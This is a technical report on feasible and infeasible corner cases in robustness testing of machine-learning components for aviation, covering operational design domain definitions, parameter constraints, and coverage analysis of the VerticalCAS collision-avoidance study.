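# Feasible and infeasible corner cases in robustness testing of machine-learning components

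## What corner cases are and what makes one infeasible

In engineering, a corner case is a situation in which two or more operating conditions take extreme or rare values at the same time, such as a very hot day at a very high airport, or heavy rain with a low sun. The name fits because the permitted ranges of two conditions, plotted on perpendicular axes, form a rectangle whose corners are the combinations of extremes. Testers examine corner cases because a system that copes with each extreme separately may still fail when they coincide, and because ordinary operation produces few examples of such combinations.

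Machine learning has made corner cases harder to find. A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose numerical settings a training program adjusts until the outputs fit a collection of examples. No engineer writes down what the model should do in each combination of conditions, so testers have to try inputs to find out how it behaves, and programs can now generate difficult inputs by the thousand. Some of those inputs describe conditions that the system will never meet. A corner case is feasible if it can occur in service and the system has to handle it. It is infeasible if it falls outside the system's specified conditions, either because it cannot occur or because the intended function excludes it.

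### The component and its domain

A trained model usually depends on other software to clean and rescale its inputs and to convert its outputs into a form the rest of the system can use. The model and this software together make up an ML component, which aviation texts call an ML constituent. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) treats the component as the lowest level at which engineers still divide a system by function. The paper was written as groundwork for an industry standard, and its worked example is a component that serves an aircraft during take-off.

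A component's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it must work. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines the term in the glossary to Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning (2024). Under this definition, an ODD consists of operating parameters, each with a range and a distribution of how often its values occur. Kaakai and colleagues group the parameters by where they arise. Environmental parameters, such as air temperature, wind or the brightness of a scene in front of a camera, describe conditions outside the aircraft. Operational parameters, such as altitude and pitch angle, describe the aircraft itself. System health parameters determine whether the component must keep working with a failed sensor or a damaged control surface. A specification that omits system health parameters does not establish whether the component must handle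 a false reading.

Two parameter ranges define a rectangle, and ten define a ten-dimensional box. The domain is often only part of that box, because it excludes some combinations of values. EASA's definition allows for this by letting the range of one parameter depend on the value of another. In an infeasible corner case, every value is within its own range, but the combination is outside the domain.

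The component in the take-off example has two parameters, altitude and speed. Altitude ranges from −1,300 to 15,000 feet, and speed ranges from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4. The Mach number is the aircraft's true airspeed divided by the local speed of sound.

Testers check such a component for stability and for robustness, which are easy to confuse. Stability means that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. EASA writes it as a condition on the model *f*:

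‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

Here x is an input, x′ is an altered version of it, δ limits how far apart x and x′ may be, and ε limits how far their outputs may then differ. A model that returned the same number for every input would satisfy this condition despite being useless. Correct behaviour can also require a large change in output after a slight change in input, such as when an aircraft crosses the speed at which a warning must come on.

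Robustness is acceptable behaviour under adverse, abnormal or unexpected inputs. EASA describes it as a system keeping its level of performance "under all foreseeable conditions". For a component, the agency divides this into generalisation, which is good performance on new data of the same kind as the training data, and robustness in adverse conditions. Adverse conditions include edge and corner cases, data from a different distribution than the training data, and adversarial cases, in which someone deliberately alters an input to cause an error. The word "foreseeable" limits robustness to conditions that somebody could expect to arise. The stability formula has no such limit, because it requires only that x′ be close to x, whether or not x′ could occur in the real world.

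### Four meanings of "corner case"

Sources broadly agree that an edge case concerns one parameter and a corner case several. They disagree about what has to be unusual.

Kaakai and colleagues define edge and corner cases by their position in the operational design domain (ODD). An edge case lies on the boundary of the ODD, with exactly one parameter at its maximum or minimum. A corner case has parameters at the ends of their admissible ranges. It is feasible if it belongs to the functional intent, which is what the component is supposed to do and for which inputs. Otherwise it is infeasible and outside the ODD.

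EASA defines a corner case by frequency, as a situation whose values on at least two parameters are each rare, meaning that few data points in the distribution have them. An infeasible corner case is then one that the functional intent excludes, as it is for Kaakai and colleagues.

BSI, the British standards body, adds the requirement that a corner case be plausible. In its vocabulary for automated vehicles, *Corner case* (2020) defines the term as a "rare but plausible combination of two or more independent parameter values" within a scenario. *Edge case* (2022) covers a single rare but plausible value.

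Researchers who build testing tools for neural networks often use "corner case" more loosely, for any input that makes the model err. BSI's January 2020 definition was close to this. It required a combination of values that were each within the system's capabilities but together formed a rare condition that challenged them. By June of that year, BSI had replaced the requirement that the combination challenge the system with a requirement that it be plausible. The change seems right for test planning, because if a corner case has to give the system trouble, the list shrinks whenever the system improves, and two suppliers with the same specification end up with different lists.

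In the take-off example, Kaakai and colleagues treat an aircraft at Mach 0 and 15,000 feet as an infeasible corner case. It probably does not qualify as a corner case under EASA's definition, because although 15,000 feet may be a rare altitude in take-off data, every take-off starts from a standstill, so Mach 0 is among the most common speeds. BSI's definition excludes it because the combination is not plausible, and "infeasible corner case" would be close to a contradiction in BSI's vocabulary. On the error-based usage, whether it is a corner case depends on what the model does, and somebody must first decide what the correct output would be for an aircraft that is stationary in mid-air.

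A tester can handle these differences by first listing the combinations in which two or more parameters have extreme or rare values, which only requires looking at the numbers. The tester can then judge whether each combination is feasible, using knowledge of the world and of the specification.

Kaakai and colleagues also define corner cases inconsistently, which affects how many are counted. Their formal definition requires "at least one" parameter at its extreme, but they require two or more when they later explain infeasible corner cases. Under the looser wording, every edge case would also be a corner case, which conflicts with their statement that the categories do not overlap. "Two or more" is the better reading in general, although the shape of real domains may be a reason for the looser wording, as the take-off example illustrates.

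None of this vocabulary is settled in law yet. In June, EASA (2026) opened a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper for comment until 12 August, so the glossary may still change. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had yet to respond to public comments on its first proposed AI regulations, published in November 2025. Kaakai and colleagues prepared their terms for an industry standard, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), which the joint committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026.

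### The take-off component, point by point

The aircraft's flight envelope is the set of speeds and altitudes at which it may fly. The take-off component operates only in the low, slow part of that envelope, and the model inside the component covers a smaller part still. In the example, developers have too few recorded take-offs from below sea level to train on, so they restrict the model to altitudes of 0 feet and above. The component has to handle altitudes between −1,300 feet and sea level by other means.

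The same point can therefore belong to different categories, depending on whose domain a tester has in mind. The paper calls data in the interior of a domain "nominal" and data outside it "outliers".

| Point | For the model | For the component |
|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.1, 0 ft | Edge case | Nominal |
| Mach 0, 0 ft | Corner case | Edge case |
| Mach 0.4, 0 ft | Corner case | Edge case |
| Mach 0.4, −1,300 ft | Outlier | Feasible corner case |
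| Mach 0, 15,000 ft | Infeasible corner case | Infeasible corner case |
| Mach 0.5, −1,300 ft | Outlier | Outlier as specified, feasible corner case as operated |

Mach 0 at 15,000 feet is infeasible because no airport has a runway that high. Each value is feasible alone, since an aircraft stands still on the runway and may pass 15,000 feet as it climbs. But the margin is only about 530 feet, because the highest civil airport, Daocheng Yading in Sichuan, lies at about 14,470 feet. A tester who discards the corner at 15,000 feet should still keep Mach 0 at 14,470 feet, which occurs on every departure from that airport.

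The looser definition may come from the shape of the component's domain. Kaakai and colleagues draw it as an irregular pentagon, where the two ranges alone would give a rectangle. When a slanting line cuts one corner off a rectangle, it leaves two new corners, and at each of these only one parameter is at the end of its overall range. Both corners are feasible and right beside the excluded region, but a tester who searches only for points with two parameters at their overall extremes would miss them. A domain with a smooth outline, such as an oval, has no corners, and Kaakai and colleagues accept that it has no feasible corner cases. Under a definition that also counts jointly rare values, such a domain can still have them.

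The point at Mach 0.4 and −1,300 feet is a feasible corner case for the component, which must handle a fast take-off from a runway far below sea level, but it is outside the model's domain. Kaakai and colleagues therefore require that the model shall not receive such an input and that the component shall receive and process it. The component's pre-processing might, for example, filter the input out and pass the task to an alternative function that doesn't use machine learning. If a tester feeds this point directly to the model and gets a wild output, the result shows little about the component. The useful test sends the point through the component's own input and checks whether the filter and the alternative function work correctly.

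The boundary of a specified domain can be wrong. For example, a domain may end at Mach 0.4 even though heavy cargo aircraft often exceed that speed during take-off. Either the designers meant to exclude these aircraft, or they missed a requirement, in which case operators will discover the omission in service and the domain in actual use extends to about Mach 0.5. In their diagram, Kaakai and colleagues label data in this added strip as outliers relative to the specification and nominal relative to operation. A failure at Mach 0.45 is therefore either irrelevant to the component's duties or a defect that cargo crews could encounter in ordinary work. Engineers need the requirements and records of real flights to determine which, because the test result can't settle it. Kaakai and colleagues therefore make outlier analysis an ongoing task and use in-service experience to refine the definition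 of the domain.

Kaakai and colleagues count every infeasible corner case as an outlier, but EASA defines an outlier as data outside the range of at least one parameter. At the infeasible point of Mach 0 and 15,000 feet, both values are inside their separate ranges. The two definitions agree only if the specification makes the ranges depend on each other, so that Mach 0 is out of range once the altitude exceeds that of the highest runway. A range check that tests each parameter separately would accept this point.

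Two further categories cover data that fall inside the domain but should not. An inlier is a value that a data-handling error has placed inside the domain. In the paper's example, a scaling mistake turns a record at Mach 0.35 and 20,000 feet into one at Mach 0.35 and 2,000 feet, so the model responds for the wrong altitude. A novelty is a point inside the domain as written that a better description would have put outside. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet, where the model gives the response appropriate to Mach 0.225 because the two-parameter domain omits air temperature, which affects the Mach number. Novelties may be impossible to detect in operation, because if the system could detect the relevant feature, the designers would presumably have made it a parameter. Whether a combination is judged feasible therefore depends on which parameters define the domain,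 and a missing parameter can hide an infeasible condition in the middle of the domain as easily as at its corners.

### Impossible, excluded, rare and harmless

Engineers who dismiss a failing test as "infeasible" may have any of several reasons in mind, and the reasons need different evidence.

Some combinations are physically impossible, which physics or arithmetic is enough to show. Suppose the take-off component also received true airspeed and air temperature. At 15 °C the speed of sound is about 340 metres per second, so an aircraft with a true airspeed of 100 metres per second is flying at about Mach 0.29. An input with that airspeed, that temperature and Mach 0.4 contradicts the definition of the Mach number, so no aircraft will ever be in that state, even though all three values can be well within their ranges.

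Excluding a case by functional intent is a design decision, and the evidence for it is a requirements document. If the designers restricted the take-off component to passenger aircraft, a freighter at Mach 0.5 is outside the domain, even if freighters often take off at that speed. EASA and Kaakai and colleagues both define infeasibility by what the functional intent excludes. Yet in explaining the runway example, Kaakai and colleagues describe infeasible corner cases as data that operation would not reasonably produce, which is a claim about the world. The two criteria usually give the same result, but the freighter is infeasible only under the first. The runway example is not physically impossible, since somebody could build a higher airport.

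A very rare combination is still feasible. The world's airlines make roughly 40 million flights a year, so a condition that arises once in a million take-offs would arise about 40 times a year if every airliner carried the component. Rarity affects how much a failure adds to the total risk, and a tester needs frequency data to estimate this. But those data are no guide to how often someone might cause the condition deliberately. For example, EASA's glossary mentions an attacker who projects images onto a runway so that a landing aid warns the pilot of an object there. Ordinary flight records would put the frequency of that event near zero.

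Whether a failure is harmless depends on its consequences, not on how often the input occurs. For example, a component might compute a badly wrong control-surface setting at Mach 0 and 0 feet, while the aircraft waits at the end of a sea-level runway. This condition occurs on every departure from such an airport, but the error may have no effect because almost no air is flowing over the surface, as long as the output is correct again before the aircraft gathers speed. Only an analysis of the whole system can establish that the error is harmless.

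Of these four, only the physically impossible state can never happen. Even so, a faulty sensor reading can give the component an input that describes such a state. Airliners measure airspeed with a pitot tube, an open tube that faces into the airflow. If ice blocks the mouth of the tube while its drain hole stays open, the reading falls towards zero. Unless other equipment flags the reading as invalid, the component could then receive Mach 0 at 15,000 feet while the aircraft is climbing normally. That combination was ruled out because no runway is that high.

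Kaakai and colleagues expect a system in operation to receive data from outside the machine-learning component's domain. In their scheme, the component must not receive these inputs. The subsystem around it must receive and process them instead, for instance by detecting that they are out of domain and switching to a function without machine learning. An input outside the ODD therefore cannot be assumed safe to ignore, and excluding it raises the question of which part of the system handles it.

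After a test campaign, a reviewer has to judge which failures could happen in service, but a wrong output looks the same whether or not the conditions that caused it could occur. If the reviewer accepts every failure on the list, the developers may spend months repairing behaviour under conditions that no aircraft will meet. If the reviewer dismisses failures as unrealistic, one of them may still happen in service.

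With two parameters, a person who knows something about airports can judge each case by hand, but the number of cases grows quickly as parameters are added. If each parameter can be at its low extreme, an ordinary value or its high extreme, two parameters give 9 combinations, of which 4 are corner cases. Ten parameters give 59,049 combinations, of which 59,028 are corner cases once the single all-ordinary combination and the 20 edge cases are excluded. That is too many to judge one at a time, so the relations between the parameters have to be written down before the tests run.

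## Specifying which combinations of conditions can occur

A specification that only gives each parameter its own range allows every combination of values within those ranges. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) defines the domain this way for a component that estimates a helicopter's weight from 14 parameters, each with a minimum and a maximum. The component must also output a flag that is "True" whenever its inputs are in the ODD. The 14 ranges form a box with 2¹⁴ = 16,384 corners, and the flag is "True" at all of them, including any that a helicopter could never reach.

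A more detailed specification can have the same gap. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen et al., 2026) proposes a table in which developers mark each attribute's values as included or excluded. Including a value also admits its combinations with every other included value. To rule out a combination, developers have to add a constraint, a rule that relates two or more parameters.

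### From parameters to constraints

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for finding rules about which combinations of conditions can occur and counting the combinations that remain. The procedure starts from a list of parameters. Werner and colleagues sort their parameters into fixed features of the scene, weather and other surroundings, moving objects (including the aircraft itself), and values that other parts of the system supply. Their scheme assumes that an unlisted attribute has no effect, and developers have to validate that assumption.

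When the list of parameters is long, Stefani and colleagues merge related ones, such as the type and intensity of precipitation. This reduces the number of combinations but can hide important distinctions. For example, light freezing rain is far more dangerous to an aircraft than light ordinary rain. Stefani and colleagues suggest temporarily splitting a merged range to see whether any new dangerous behaviour appears.

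The next task is to find the dependencies. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, which an expert can check one at a time, but some relations involve three parameters, such as the one between Mach number, airspeed and temperature. EASA expects specialists in both the component and the surrounding system to review the ranges and their interdependencies. For each relation, they need to establish whether it is a law or only a tendency. They can then write it as a condition that a program can evaluate, rather than as a remark such as "high altitudes are unusual at low speed".

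Continuous parameters have infinitely many values, so the tester divides each range into intervals. One interval from each parameter makes a bin. If B₁, …, Bₙ are the sets of intervals and C is the set of constraints, then

B = B₁ × B₂ × … × Bₙ

B_reduced = {b ∈ B : b satisfies every constraint in C}

and coverage is the share of B_reduced that contains at least one tested point. Wide bins can hide an untested trouble spot, but halving every interval multiplies the number of bins by 2ⁿ. Some bins straddle a constraint, with feasible points on one side and infeasible points on the other. The cautious choice is to keep any bin that contains a feasible point.

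Each exclusion also needs a written reason, because the reasons vary widely. According to the helicopter paper, developers may narrow a range because their datasets cover part of it poorly or because the model behaves poorly there. Both are legitimate reasons to limit what a model does, but neither means that the excluded conditions cannot occur. Helicopters still fly through a corner that developers removed because the model fails there, and without a recorded reason a later reader could easily take that corner for an impossible one.

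### Laws and tendencies

An exact constraint follows from arithmetic, geometry or physics. It always holds if its premises are true. Those premises often include a number that somebody chose, such as an aircraft's maximum rate of climb.

Other relations have no formula, and only records can show how strong they are. Fog usually comes with light wind, for instance. Statisticians have several ways to describe such a relation. A copula is a function that joins the separate distributions of two parameters into a joint one:

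P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(F(x), G(y))

Here F(x) is the probability that X is at most x, and G(y) is the same for Y. If the parameters are independent, C(u, v) is uv. A vine copula combines copulas for pairs of parameters into a distribution over many parameters. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which the probabilities for each parameter depend on the values of a few others. For example, the probability of icing can depend on temperature and humidity.

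These models are least reliable in the corners, where several conditions are extreme at once. Suppose that one flight in 1,000 meets extreme wind and one in 1,000 meets extreme rain. If the two are independent, one flight in a million meets both, but if the same storms always bring both, one in 1,000 does. Ordinary records contain so few joint extremes that it may be hard to tell these cases apart, and the estimate then depends on the form of the model. Under the Gaussian copula, a common choice, two imperfectly correlated parameters become closer to independent the further out their extremes lie. A tester who picks it for convenience is therefore partly assuming that joint extremes are rare.

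A condition's absence from flight records is weak evidence that it cannot occur. If it does not appear in n independent flights, the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability per flight is about 3/n. A million flights without it are therefore compatible with a rate of three per million, or about 120 occurrences in a year of 40 million flights. Past flights may also be a poor guide to future ones, because flights cancelled in bad weather left no record of how that weather would have affected the component.

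Stefani and colleagues allow testers to filter out improbable combinations only if the certification authority agrees. If the authority wants every combination tested regardless of likelihood, testers can't use a copula to shorten the list, but it can still help them decide which combinations to test first.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, rely on data much more heavily. They consider some links between parameters, such as those that depend on weather, almost impossible to define beforehand, so they derive the entire domain from records. Their method centres a bell-shaped function αᵢ on each recorded condition. The function equals 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 with distance. The method then combines the functions:

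α(x) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x))

A condition x is in the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold. Developers choose a false-exclusion budget, which is the share of genuine conditions they are willing to lose, and use held-out records to set the threshold to match. With a budget of 1%, the domain omits about one genuine condition in a hundred. This is an average over all conditions, so the omissions could be concentrated in the corners, where records are sparsest. However, the method merges near-identical records and ignores how often each condition occurred when it draws the domain. A corner that one flight reached therefore gets its own bell-shaped function, just as a cruise condition that thousands of flights reached does. A filter based on likelihood would probably delete that corner.

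### The VerticalCAS study

Stefani and colleagues tried their procedure on VerticalCAS, an open-source example of a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Julian and Kochenderfer created it in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), modeling it on early versions of the real ACAS X system. Once a second, VerticalCAS gives the pilot of one aircraft, the ownship, one of nine advisories about an approaching aircraft, the intruder. The advisories range from "clear of conflict" to an order to climb or descend at 2,500 ft/min or more. They are meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. The advisories originally came from a 1.22-gigabyte table, which Julian and Kochenderfer compressed into neural networks of 103 kilobytes. The networks give the same advisory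 as the table 94.9% of the time.

Five variables describe an encounter.

| Variable | Range in the study | Intervals | Intervals after fixing two variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, h | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Ownship's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach, t | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
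| Previous advisory | Nine values | 9 | 1 |
| **Combinations** | | **55,296,000** | **192,000** |

Most of the reduction comes from fixing two variables. Stefani and colleagues reduced the previous advisory to one interval because it serves to keep successive advisories consistent and does not describe where the aircraft are. They did the same with the intruder's vertical rate because the intruder flies level in all their scenarios.

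They then applied two constraints. One is a limit on altitude, which follows from how fast the ownship can move. Since the intruder stays level, only the ownship can close the vertical gap, at no more than 3,200 ft/min. In t seconds it can therefore close at most 3,200t/60 ft. A near-collision needs a gap of no more than 100 ft at closest approach, so the gap t seconds earlier can be at most 100 ft larger than the distance the ownship can close. The domain itself ends at 1,500 ft, which gives

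h_max(t) = min(1,500, 100 + 3,200t/60) ft

With 10 seconds left, the limit is 100 + 533 = 633 ft, and the study drops intruders more than 633 ft above or below the ownship. The limit rises to 100 + 1,387 = 1,487 ft with 26 seconds left and reaches 1,500 ft at 26.25 seconds. For all longer times, the constraint excludes nothing. The formula assumes the ownship can reach its maximum rate instantly, which no aircraft can do, so in this respect it tends to keep too many intruders.

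The other constraint removes diverging encounters, in which the ownship is below the intruder and descending, or above it and climbing. Stefani and colleagues consider these non-critical because the gap is growing.

Together, the constraints leave 76,416 of the 192,000 combinations, about 40%. The paper does not give a separate total for each constraint, but the totals follow from the bin sizes. The altitude limit removes 39,168 combinations, leaving 152,832, and the diverging rule then removes exactly half of those.

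To measure coverage, Stefani and colleagues used 1.97 million rows of data from their earlier simulations. The rows fall into only 6,455 of the 192,000 bins, or 3.36%. Of the 76,416 bins that the constraints allow, 2,001 contain data, or 2.62%. Low coverage was to be expected because the simulations weren't designed for it. The list of the other 74,415 allowed bins is useful because testers can turn them into new scenarios. A bin counts as covered if it contains at least one test, even if the component gave the wrong advisory there.

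### Whether the exclusions lose anything

Stefani and colleagues state that their reduction discards no combination relevant to safety. They also describe states above the altitude limit as "highly unlikely" to reach a conflict, which is a weaker claim. The objections below come from this report's analysis of their published rules and numbers and are not findings of the paper.

The constraints excluded 4,454 bins that the simulations had visited (6,455 minus 2,001). Since these states can occur, the constraints must have excluded them as harmless rather than impossible. It makes sense that there are so many, because an advisory that works turns a converging encounter into a diverging one.

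Some diverging encounters are dangerous even if the component does nothing wrong. For example, an ownship might be 20 ft below a level intruder and descending at 120 ft/min, with 20 seconds to closest approach. The gap will grow to only 60 ft by then, well below the 100 ft threshold for a near-collision. The component needs to order a faster descent, but the study excludes the bin that would test whether it does. About 470 of the excluded bins have midpoints from which the aircraft would end up less than 100 ft apart if both held their vertical rates.

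A wrong advisory can also turn a safe diverging encounter into a converging one. Suppose the ownship is 500 ft below a level intruder, 25 seconds before closest approach, and descending at 1,500 ft/min (25 ft/s). If it keeps descending at that rate, it will be 1,125 ft below the intruder at closest approach. But suppose the component issues an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min, and the pilot responds at once with the gentlest acceleration that Julian and Kochenderfer allow for this advisory, 8.33 ft/s². The aircraft takes 6 seconds to reach the advised climb rate, by which time it is back at its starting height. In the remaining 19 seconds it climbs 475 ft and passes 25 ft below the intruder.

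A slower pilot only changes which encounters are at risk. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) lists a delay of 5 seconds for most ACAS X advisories. With that delay, the same wrong order leaves a gap of 275 ft, but an ownship that starts 250 ft below the intruder again ends up 25 ft below it.

One argument for the exclusion is that VerticalCAS issues a new advisory every second. About 3 seconds after the wrong advisory in the original example, the ownship stops descending and begins to climb, which takes it into converging bins that the study keeps. If the component behaves correctly there, it can cancel the climb with about 22 seconds to spare. The error becomes dangerous if it persists or is corrected too late.

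Julian and Kochenderfer proved that their networks prevent near-collisions with an intruder in level flight as long as the pilot reacts promptly and stays within set limits on acceleration. With a delay of 3 seconds, the proof failed because the networks could keep reversing their advice while the pilot was still following an earlier instruction. Adding a rule against multiple reversals restored the proof. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) studied a related system that gives turning instructions. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience and an intruder that flies straight, and still found encounters in which the system fails to prevent a collision.

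Dropping the diverging rule would be a fairly easy remedy for VerticalCAS. The altitude limit already retains every state in which the ownship could reach a level intruder's altitude by closest approach, whatever the component orders. Without the diverging rule, the number of bins would fall by 20% instead of 60%, leaving 152,832 to cover.

When the previous advisory is held fixed, bin counts can hide gaps in coverage. Julian and Kochenderfer trained nine separate networks, one for each previous advisory. In a system built that way, a single data point can mark a bin as covered even though eight of the nine networks have never run there. In the example of the wrong climb, one network makes the error and another has to correct it.

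Fixing the intruder's vertical rate at zero leaves out every encounter in which the intruder climbs or descends. If the intruder can also climb or descend at 3,200 ft/min, the vertical gap can close at 6,400 ft/min, and the altitude limit at 10 seconds rises from 633 to 1,167 ft. Stefani and colleagues note that the limit should then use the sum of both maximum rates. The diverging rule would need to change too. An ownship below the intruder and descending at 500 ft/min counts as diverging, but if the intruder is descending at 2,000 ft/min, the two are converging at 1,500 ft/min.

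Cleaveland and colleagues point out that earlier proofs about ACAS X also assumed a constant horizontal and vertical velocity for the intruder. They replaced this assumption with a model in which each pilot decides independently, but still had to cap the intruder's acceleration because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more manoeuvrable aircraft. That cap is a better constraint than requiring the intruder to fly level, because engineers can compare it with how real aircraft accelerate.

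The altitude limit has two smaller weaknesses. First, it does not account for danger after closest approach. An aircraft that passes another at a relative speed of 50 ft/s stays within 500 ft horizontally for up to 10 seconds afterwards, during which the ownship can close another 533 ft vertically. Second, the published total exactly matches a count that keeps or drops each bin according to its midpoint. That rule excludes a state 140 ft vertically from the intruder 0.9 seconds before closest approach, even though the limit at that moment is 148 ft. Keeping every bin that contains a point within the limit would add about 1,100 bins.

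Stefani and colleagues present the study as a compact demonstration of the procedure and its numbers as illustrative. The study works well as a demonstration because the constraints are explicit enough for others to find the errors in them.

### Fog, glare and other conditions in images

The altitude limit is easy to write because height and time are numbers and a simple law connects them. A camera image consists of numbers too, but no range of pixel values corresponds to "foggy". EASA accepts that some parameters, especially in computer vision, must be defined by their meaning, and that nobody can codify every possible image background.

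Meteorologists measure fog by visibility, roughly the distance V at which a dark object against the sky keeps only 2% of its contrast, and call the condition fog when V is below 1,000 metres. In uniform fog, the share of contrast that remains at distance d is about e^(−3.9d/V). With a visibility of 1,000 metres, an object 200 metres away keeps 46% of its contrast and one 1,000 metres away keeps 2%. A single image can therefore show clear runway markings in the foreground and nothing at the far end. A specification can set a minimum visibility, but the same visibility can produce both easy and hopeless images, depending on what the component has to detect and how far away it is.

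Glare is even harder to specify because it depends on the angle between the sun and the camera, cloud, wet surfaces, dirt on the lens and the exposure setting. Developers sometimes use a substitute that is easier to check, such as time of day. Torens and Gupta (2025) list lighting, rain, snow and fog as possible ODD parameters and give operation between 10 am and 2 pm as an example of a constraint. But time of day is a poor guide to glare because the sun's height also depends on latitude and season. At 60° north in midwinter, the sun is less than 7° above the horizon even at noon, so it is low throughout those hours.

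Constraints are better written for the scene than for the pixels. If developers record the time, place, camera direction, temperature and visibility for each image, they can use many exact relations between these conditions as constraints. At 60° north, for example, the sun never stands higher than about 53°, so a post on level ground always casts a shadow at least about three-quarters of its height. An image of an airport at that latitude with shorter shadows shows an impossible scene, however realistic it looks.

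Scene parameters also have limits. Werner and colleagues observe that a model may capture weather only indirectly, through its effect on the image. Developers must still list weather in the ODD and collect data for it, but in operation the component can't check a visibility constraint unless another instrument measures visibility. The procedure of Stefani and colleagues also needs parameters that are continuous or at least ordered. Testers can convert times of day into illumination levels, but background types have no natural order, so the method can't handle them. Experts have to judge examples of these instead, and where they disagree, the sensible default is to keep the condition in the domain.

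### Two ways for a constraint to be wrong

A constraint can exclude a condition that occurs in service, or keep one that never will. Data-driven methods are prone to both errors. A filter that removes improbable combinations may delete a corner case that does occur. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the recorded points, tends to keep combinations that never occur. Christensen and colleagues reject it because it can enclose regions outside the true domain.

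Keeping an impossible condition wastes work. Testers try to build a scenario for it, and developers may repair a failure that no one will ever experience. Both delay work on real conditions. But the mistake is visible, because nobody can produce a valid test for the condition and its bin stays on the list of uncovered ones. Eventually someone asks why and writes the missing constraint.

If a condition that can occur is wrongly excluded, the test results don't show the error. Its bin is removed from the list, no test covers it, and coverage can still reach 100%. The error can even look like progress, because the quickest way to raise coverage is to declare the uncovered bins infeasible. In the VerticalCAS study, declaring all 74,415 uncovered bins infeasible would raise coverage from 2.62% to 100% without any new simulations. A reviewer should therefore be more suspicious of a constraint added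 after the tests had run.

If the system also uses its constraints to reject inputs during operation, people can at least notice a wrong exclusion, because the component keeps handing over control in conditions it should handle. If the system doesn't reject these inputs, the component acts on them even though nobody tested them.

Stefani and colleagues aim to remove a bin only when they can prove it infeasible or non-critical, and to keep every uncertain bin. Whether testers can run all the bins they keep depends on the type of test. Restoring the diverging encounters would add 76,416 bins, which would take about 21 hours to simulate at one second each. If each bin needed a flight, nobody could afford to test them all. Testers would then have to sample the uncertain bins and describe them as partly tested, which is more honest than calling them infeasible.

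### Reopening exclusions

Service data can show that an exclusion was wrong if the aircraft records inputs from outside the domain instead of discarding them. EASA calls for methods to detect drift in recorded data, meaning changes over time in the environment or in the associated data. Torens and Gupta likewise describe supervising conditions during operation as mandatory, including checking that they match the training distribution. Werner and colleagues add the expected distribution of each parameter, and where possible the sensor that measures it, to the ODD table, which provides a baseline for comparison.

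Such monitoring usually checks one parameter at a time, so it can miss a new combination of ordinary values. It is better to store each exclusion as a rule that a program can run over the flight records. The grounds for reconsidering an exclusion depend on why the developers made it.

| Excluded condition | Recorded reason | What should reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed, temperature and Mach number that contradict one another | Impossible by definition | Nothing, for the physical state; repeated readings mean a faulty sensor or data error |
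| Vertical gap above h_max(t) | Out of reach at 3,200 ft/min with a level intruder | Aircraft with faster vertical rates, or intruders that climb or descend |
| Diverging encounter | Judged harmless | A separation of less than 100 ft later in the same encounter |
| Two weather extremes together | Estimated probability below an agreed limit | More occurrences than the estimate allows |
| Part of a range with few records | Too little data to train on | Enough new records to train and test the model |

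One verified observation of a state refutes a claim that it cannot occur. Engineers first have to establish that the aircraft really was in that state, because a blocked sensor can report an impossible one. If developers excluded a state because they judged it harmless, its occurrence alone doesn't refute that judgment, as the 4,454 visited bins illustrate. Engineers also need to check how the encounter ended.

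If developers exclude a combination of conditions because it is statistically unlikely, they need to count how often it occurs in operation. Suppose a model puts the probability of some combination at one in 10 million per flight, and the fleet then makes a million flights, so the expected number of occurrences is 0.1. If the estimate is correct, the chance of seeing exactly one occurrence is about 9%, so a single sighting justifies a closer look. The chance of seeing two or more is about 0.5%, which is good reason to discard the estimate. The developers should fix these thresholds before the data arrive, because afterwards they can always find a reason to treat an awkward observation as a fluke.

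Reconsidering one exclusion can affect others that depend on the same assumption. If flight records showed an ownship closing on a level intruder at 4,000 ft/min, the altitude limit at 10 seconds would rise from 633 ft to 767 ft, and the limit would also rise at all other times up to 26 seconds. The ODD's range for the ownship's vertical rate, which ends at 3,200 ft/min, would also be wrong.

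## Why standard robustness tests include infeasible inputs

Written constraints keep infeasible inputs out of a test campaign only if the test generators apply them, and most generators have no place to enter a constraint. They work from a list of ranges, a limit on how far an input may change, a set of image distortions, or a target for the neural network's internal activations. Each of these allows inputs that cannot occur in operation.

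### Combinations of range limits

The simplest way to produce corner cases is to set every parameter to the minimum or maximum of its range and test all the combinations. With ten parameters, this gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 corners. Suppose the ten parameters form five separate pairs, and in each pair one of the four joint extremes cannot occur, like zero speed at the highest altitude. Each pair's constraint leaves three-quarters of the corners, so the number of feasible corners is

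1,024 × (3/4)⁵ = 243

The other 781 corners, or 76%, break at least one constraint, although each constraint alone rules out only a quarter.

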